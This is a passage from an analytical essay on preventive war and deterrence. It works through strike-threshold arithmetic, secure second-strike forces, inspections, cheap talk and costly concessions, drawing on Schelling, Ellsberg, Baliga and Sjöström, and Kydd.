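Betts says that the peaceful end of the Cold War showed that waiting was wise. Advocates of preventive war had claimed that war was inevitable, and the peaceful end is good evidence against that claim, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk of war was low. Suppose the annual chance of an all-out nuclear war was either 0.1 percent or 2 percent, and both seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of getting through 45 years without such a war would be 96 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second. An outside observer who saw humanity survive should raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to 70 percent.

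People judging a risk from within their own history may have even less evidence. If a war would have killed everyone, their survival is only weak evidence that the risk was low, because nobody would have been left to record the other outcome. The same is true of the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions. On one view, survival then gives them no evidence about how high the risk was. This may be too strong for nuclear war, which some people would probably have survived. The effect is also weaker for losses that destroy a government but leave its people alive, which is why historians can read German documents about 1914.

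Near misses are more informative because people survive to describe them, but their outcomes alone are not enough to judge how likely disaster was. Ten alarms like Petrov's could easily all pass without a launch even if each had a 5 percent chance of causing one. To estimate the risk, investigators have to examine what stopped each alarm from escalating and whether that safeguard would have worked with another officer on duty.

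## Change the game so that restraint is safe

Parties can make restraint safer by changing the ruin probabilities that set the strike threshold, or by changing what each expects the other to do. When the loss from ruin is very large, the threshold is close to *r*/(*r* + *t* − *q*), where *r* is a party's probability of ruin if it alone strikes, *q* if both strike and *t* if only the other strikes. In the earlier example, *r*, *q* and *t* were 1, 50 and 90 percent, which put the threshold at 2.4 percent. If two such rivals each put the chance of an attack at 5 percent, both should strike. The table shows how single changes, and one combination of changes, affect that choice.

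| Change | Strike threshold | Estimated chance of attack | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 5% | Strike |
| The victim can retaliate, so *r* rises to 20% | 33% | 5% | Restrain |
| The victim is better protected, so *t* falls to 60% | 9.1% | 5% | Restrain |
| Inspectors find no preparations for an attack | 2.4% | 1% | Restrain |
| Retaliation and protection together | 67% | 5% | Restrain |

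The inspection row assumes that inspectors notice 80 percent of real preparations and never raise false alarms. Liability, prize-sharing, and rights or payments for AIs change other payoffs.

The attacker bears the risk *r*, so a party can raise its rival's threshold for attacking by building a force able to retaliate. It can also raise its own threshold by protecting itself.

### Forces that can strike second

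Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that American planners were confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. One obsolete bomb could destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so deterrence depends on what would survive an attack. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. He compared vulnerable forces to two gunmen in the Old West, either of whom could kill the other and live by shooting first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by shooting first.

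Schelling concluded that the safest weapons for both sides are ones that can survive an attack and punish the attacker, but cannot destroy the other side's weapons. Missile submarines came close to this. He thought the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines while hoping that none existed. He accepted the ugly consequence of his reasoning, which is that weapons that can only kill civilians are the reassuring ones, and each side holds the other's population hostage.

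In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) worked out which weapons raise the threshold. His "critical risk" is the strike threshold for a party whose payoff from striking is the same whether or not the other side was about to attack. It equals (peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first), where each term is the party's payoff from that outcome. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles raise the rival's threshold because they make striking first worse for the rival.

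Ellsberg's cautionary example was a proposal to put exposed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly lower its payoff from striking first and would add little deterrence. But they would do far more damage to the Soviet Union if the United States struck first. The figures below illustrate his argument, with peace worth 10 to each side.

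| | Strikes first | Is struck first | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, before | −40 | −100 | 45% |
| Soviet Union, after | −42 | −200 | 25% |
| United States, before | −60 | −100 | 64% |
| United States, after | −20 | −100 | 27% |

Both thresholds fall. Soviet planners could also see that striking first had become more attractive to the United States, which would give them a reason to think an American attack was more likely.

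### Why fewer missiles can be more dangerous

If the number of missiles that would survive an attack matters more than the total, cutting the total can do harm. Schelling imagined a treaty that limits both sides to the same number of missiles. Each side needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles allowed to each side | Share an attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
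|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 1/2 | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Just over 3/4 | More than 800 |
| 800 | Just over 7/8 | More than 2,400 |

Firing one missile at each target leaves half the targets intact, two leaves a quarter, and three leaves an eighth. Under a limit of 200, a side could disarm the other by hiding a handful of extra missiles, but under a limit of 800 it would have to hide more than 1,600. A high limit therefore makes a surprise attack harder and makes cheating less tempting and harder to conceal.

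Schelling called this picture greatly simplified and did not offer it as a general case for arms races. The argument depends heavily on the 50 percent figure. If each missile had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, 800 missiles fired at 800 would leave only about 80, so equal numbers would no longer protect either side. Missiles that each carried several warheads would have a similar effect. Larger arsenals also create more opportunities for accidents. The argument is a good reason to check how many weapons would survive an attack after any proposed cut, but it gives little reason to oppose cuts in general. For example, removing the exposed missiles in Ellsberg's example would raise both thresholds.

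### What retaliation leaves open

A force that can strike second deters only an attacker that weighs the consequences. Ellsberg listed several ways deterrence could fail even when the calculation favoured peace. One side may have misjudged the other's payoffs, those payoffs may change during a crisis, leaders may act on impulse, or subordinates may act without authority. A wider gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking cannot rule out these failures, but Ellsberg thought it made each less likely, partly because leaders with more to lose would guard more carefully against accidents.

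The remaining risk recurs every year. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, notes that a 1 percent annual chance of failure would make a nuclear war more likely than not within an 85-year life, while one in 100 million would be acceptable. Nobody knows the true figure, so having submarines at sea doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable.

Protecting people can lower a party's threshold for striking first. Suppose a party whose rival can retaliate has *r* at 20 percent, *q* at 50 and *t* at 90. It then builds shelters and city defences. These work best against the few weapons the rival would have left after a first strike, so *r* falls to 2 percent, while *q* falls only to 45 and *t* to 85. The party is now safer whatever happens, but its strike threshold has dropped from 33 percent to about 5 percent. A rival that sees the shelters going up has good reason to worry, even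 if the party built them only out of fear. Hardening missile silos is less provocative than sheltering cities, because it preserves the party's power to retaliate without weakening the rival's.

Secure nuclear forces can also weaken threats to defend allies. If the Soviet Union knew that it could always retaliate, it might doubt that the United States would start a nuclear war to defend an ally. Schelling answered that limited retaliation would then become more believable, because the other side would be less likely to mistake it for the start of an all-out attack. He admitted that keeping such an exchange limited might be very hard. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that he and the US government wanted both stability and the ability to coerce, although the two were often at odds. They conflict when a government wants its rival to fear a first strike, because it cannot also reassure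 the rival that none will come.

### Time to check an alarm

In the earlier example of a warning system, the chance of an attack after an alarm was 8.7 percent, so a party with a threshold of 2.4 percent would strike. Suppose it had time to check a second, independent sensor that was equally reliable. If that sensor stayed silent, the chance of an attack would fall to 0.5 percent, and the party should wait.

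Schelling pointed out that longer warning helps only if a government can do something useful with the time. If it responds to a doubtful alarm by attacking, it may turn a false alarm into a war. It can instead put its bombers in the air so that an enemy can't destroy them on the ground, but they have to land before their fuel runs out. By then the government must have reached some arrangement with its rival, or it will face the same choice again with tired crews. Schelling therefore advised governments to work out in advance what they would demand and how they could check that the other side had complied.

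More sensitive warning systems are also risky, because each side's false alarms endanger the other. Both might gain by agreeing to react more slowly, but neither could enforce the agreement because neither can see the other's rules for interpreting an alarm. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the poorer side's system. A secure retaliatory force helps more than any sensor because it removes the need to hurry. If the threshold for acting is 33 percent, a side should wait when an alarm is 8.7 percent likely to be real.

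### What inspections reveal

Inspectors can change each side's estimate of how likely the other is to attack, even if no weapons change. Schelling distinguished between inspection designed to find what a government wants to hide and inspection that lets a government prove its innocence. The second kind matters most in a crisis, when two governments that are not planning to attack both want to show it quickly. Schelling recommended giving inspectors more staff, mobility and means of communication than their routine work required, so that they could help governments do this in an emergency. Inspectors sent to check a ban on nuclear tests, for example, might also be able to confirm that bombers were still on the ground.

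But inspections can expose forces that are safe only because nobody knows where they are. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised a very large share of America's B-36 bombers, then its main means of retaliation. An enemy could have done little with a general knowledge of this risk, but with inspectors at the bases it would have known exactly when to attack. Suppose inspections reveal so many targets that the risk of retaliation to an attacker falls from 20 to 5 percent. With *q* and *t* unchanged at 50 and 90 percent, the attacker's threshold drops from 33 to 11 percent. Inspections would then have to lower suspicion a good deal to offset this.

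Baliga and Sjöström show that ending doubt about whether a country has weapons can cause an attack, even if inspectors don't reveal where the weapons are. In their model, a small country does not know whether a powerful neighbour is greedy or frightened. Suppose a greedy neighbour would attack if it thought the country less than 30 percent likely to be armed, and a frightened one would attack if it thought this more than 60 percent likely. If the country starts a weapons programme with a 40 percent chance of success and keeps the result secret, neither kind of neighbour attacks. If inspectors published the result, a greedy neighbour would attack if the programme had failed, and a frightened one would attack if it had succeeded. With both kinds equally likely, the chance of an attack would rise from zero to 50 percent.

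Secrecy works here only because some range of doubt deters the greedy neighbour without alarming the frightened one. If the frightened neighbour would attack once it saw a 30 percent chance that the country was armed, and the greedy one would hold back only above 60 percent, secrecy could not stop both. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Saddam Hussein may have hidden his lack of weapons to create "deterrence by doubt". If so, the policy failed in 2003, when American intelligence agencies were far surer that he was armed than the strategy allows. An unarmed country that knows its enemy is frightened does better to let inspectors in.

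### Messages that cost nothing

Talking costs less than submarines or inspections, but Aumann's argument suggests that it should achieve nothing, since every leader gains if the opponent believes a promise of restraint. Baliga and Sjöström found that talking can still help in their conflict game. In the earlier case, a leader's private cost of attacking lies anywhere from 0 to 10, attacking a restrained opponent brings a gain of 0.1, and suffering an attack while restrained brings a loss of 12. Without communication, everyone attacks, although only 1 percent of leaders are committed hawks.

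Now suppose that both leaders, before acting, simultaneously call themselves a hawk or a dove. These statements aren't binding and don't directly change either leader's payoffs. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe, leaders fall into three groups.

| Leader | Cost of attacking | Share of leaders | Says | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.5 | 15% | Dove | Always |
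| Fairly tough | 1.5 to 2.1 | 5% | Hawk | Unless the other also says "hawk" |
| Peaceable | Above 2.1 | 80% | Dove | Only if the other says "hawk" |

With these figures, 63 percent of pairs stay at peace, compared with none before. If one leader in 1,000 is a committed hawk, the share is 85 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as committed hawks become rarer.

Saying "dove" makes the opponent more likely to hold back, but a fairly tough leader may still say "hawk" to avoid uncertainty. A leader who exchanges "dove" with an opponent cannot tell whether that opponent is peaceable or very tough, while a leader who says "hawk" usually ends up in a conflict but always knows what the opponent will do. For a fairly tough leader with an attack cost of 1.8, the expected loss is 1.71 from saying "hawk", 1.72 from saying "dove" and then striking, and 1.93 from saying "dove" and then holding back,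 because the opponent may attack. A peaceable leader with a cost of 5 loses 4.7 by saying "hawk" and only 2.1 by saying "dove". A very tough leader also prefers "dove", since it offers a chance to attack someone who is off guard.

Fear also stops spreading when the fairly tough leaders no longer say "dove". After both leaders say "dove", each puts the chance that the other is very tough at about 16 percent, just low enough for even the toughest of the peaceable leaders to take the risk. Leaders who both say "hawk" can also relax, because each has shown that they are not a committed hawk.

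Real governments probably wouldn't follow this script exactly. They would have to understand that two hawkish statements mean peace, and act on differences as small as that between 1.71 and 1.72. If they ignore the messages, everyone strikes as before. A terminal loss also makes the arrangement much more fragile. When the loss from being attacked is 12, the arrangement can work with up to about 8 percent committed hawks, but when the loss is 1,000, the limit is about 0.06 percent. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve a problem caused by false alarms, and that it doesn't help when the advantage of striking first is so large that most leaders would attack a restrained opponent.

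The result is still an important correction to Aumann's pessimism, because it shows that talk can convey information when leaders differ in how much they value certainty. Leaders who use tough language may still reach agreement. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

### How a third party can provoke

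Messages can also cause conflicts that would not otherwise have happened. In a later version of the game, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in one country who wants its leader to strike and knows how reluctant the leader is to do so. The extremist can only make a public gesture. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which they say helped to spark the second Palestinian uprising.

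In the earlier example, where a leader gains 1 by attacking a restrained opponent and loses 5 if attacked while restrained, 17 percent of leaders strike when there is no extremist. An extremist has no reason to provoke the other country if the leader at home will strike anyway or cannot be persuaded to strike, since the provocation would only anger that country. The extremist therefore provokes only when the leader at home is wavering, which here means having an attack cost between about 1.7 and 3. A foreign leader who sees a provocation therefore expects an attack. Half of all possible foreign leaders then strike in self-defence, and the wavering leader at home strikes because of that danger.

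Both leaders know what the extremist wants and would like to ignore him. But a leader who expects the other to react cannot safely do nothing. Even the extremist's silence does some harm, because it may mean that the leader at home is already so aggressive that a provocation is unnecessary. In this example, silence raises the share of foreign leaders who strike from 17 to 18 percent. Baliga and Sjöström leave open how far the two leaders could undo a provocation by talking directly.

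### Concessions that an aggressor would refuse

A government that doubts its rival's words may be persuaded if the rival gives something up. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. A concession then persuades because an aggressive state would not have made it.

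Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model in two stages, with a smaller or larger issue at stake in the first. In the second stage, a peaceful state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while an aggressive state gets 1 and 2. A state that cooperates and is exploited loses 1, and mutual refusal is worth 0. The first stage has the same payoffs multiplied by *z*. If each state thinks the other is peaceful with probability *w*, and *w* is below one half, cooperation in the first stage separates the two types when

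2*w* ≤ *z* ≤ 2*w*/(1 − 2*w*).

If *z* is below this range, an aggressive state cooperates at first, because it gives up little and can gain more by cheating later. If *z* is above it, even a peaceful state won't risk cooperating. When *w* is one third, the range runs from about 0.67 to 2. At *z* = 1, a peaceful state expects 0.67 from cooperating and 0.33 from refusing, while for an aggressive state the two figures are reversed.

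Some value of *z* always works, however little the states trust each other, and Kydd concludes that peaceful states can always find a way to cooperate. But the range of workable values narrows quickly as trust falls, and with *w* at 10 percent it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25. A larger loss from being exploited also narrows the range. If that loss is 1,000 instead of 1 and *w* is one third, the largest workable concession is only 0.1 percent bigger than the smallest. Peaceful and aggressive states both fear such a loss so much that the aggressive state's extra gain from cheating hardly distinguishes them.

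Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, who played for small sums of money. As predicted, peaceful pairs cooperated most in the second stage when the first-stage stakes were intermediate. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first stage counted for a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85 percent when it counted for twice as much. But reassurance worked less well than the model predicted. When players had only a one-third chance of facing a peaceful partner, 60 to 80 percent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes.

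Misjudging the size of a concession can be dangerous. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its navy to 35 percent of Britain's, and the British government thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking. But the limit constrained him too little to show whether he was sincere. Baliga and Sjöström call Hitler's approach an insincere dovish strategy, since he signed treaties he did not intend to respect.

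When the possible loss is terminal, a party should therefore look for concessions that give up its power to attack while keeping its power to survive and retaliate. In Ellsberg's example, it could scrap its exposed missiles and keep its submarines. An aggressive state would be reluctant to do this because it would lose the ability to strike first, but a peaceful state could do it without its survival depending on how the other side responds.
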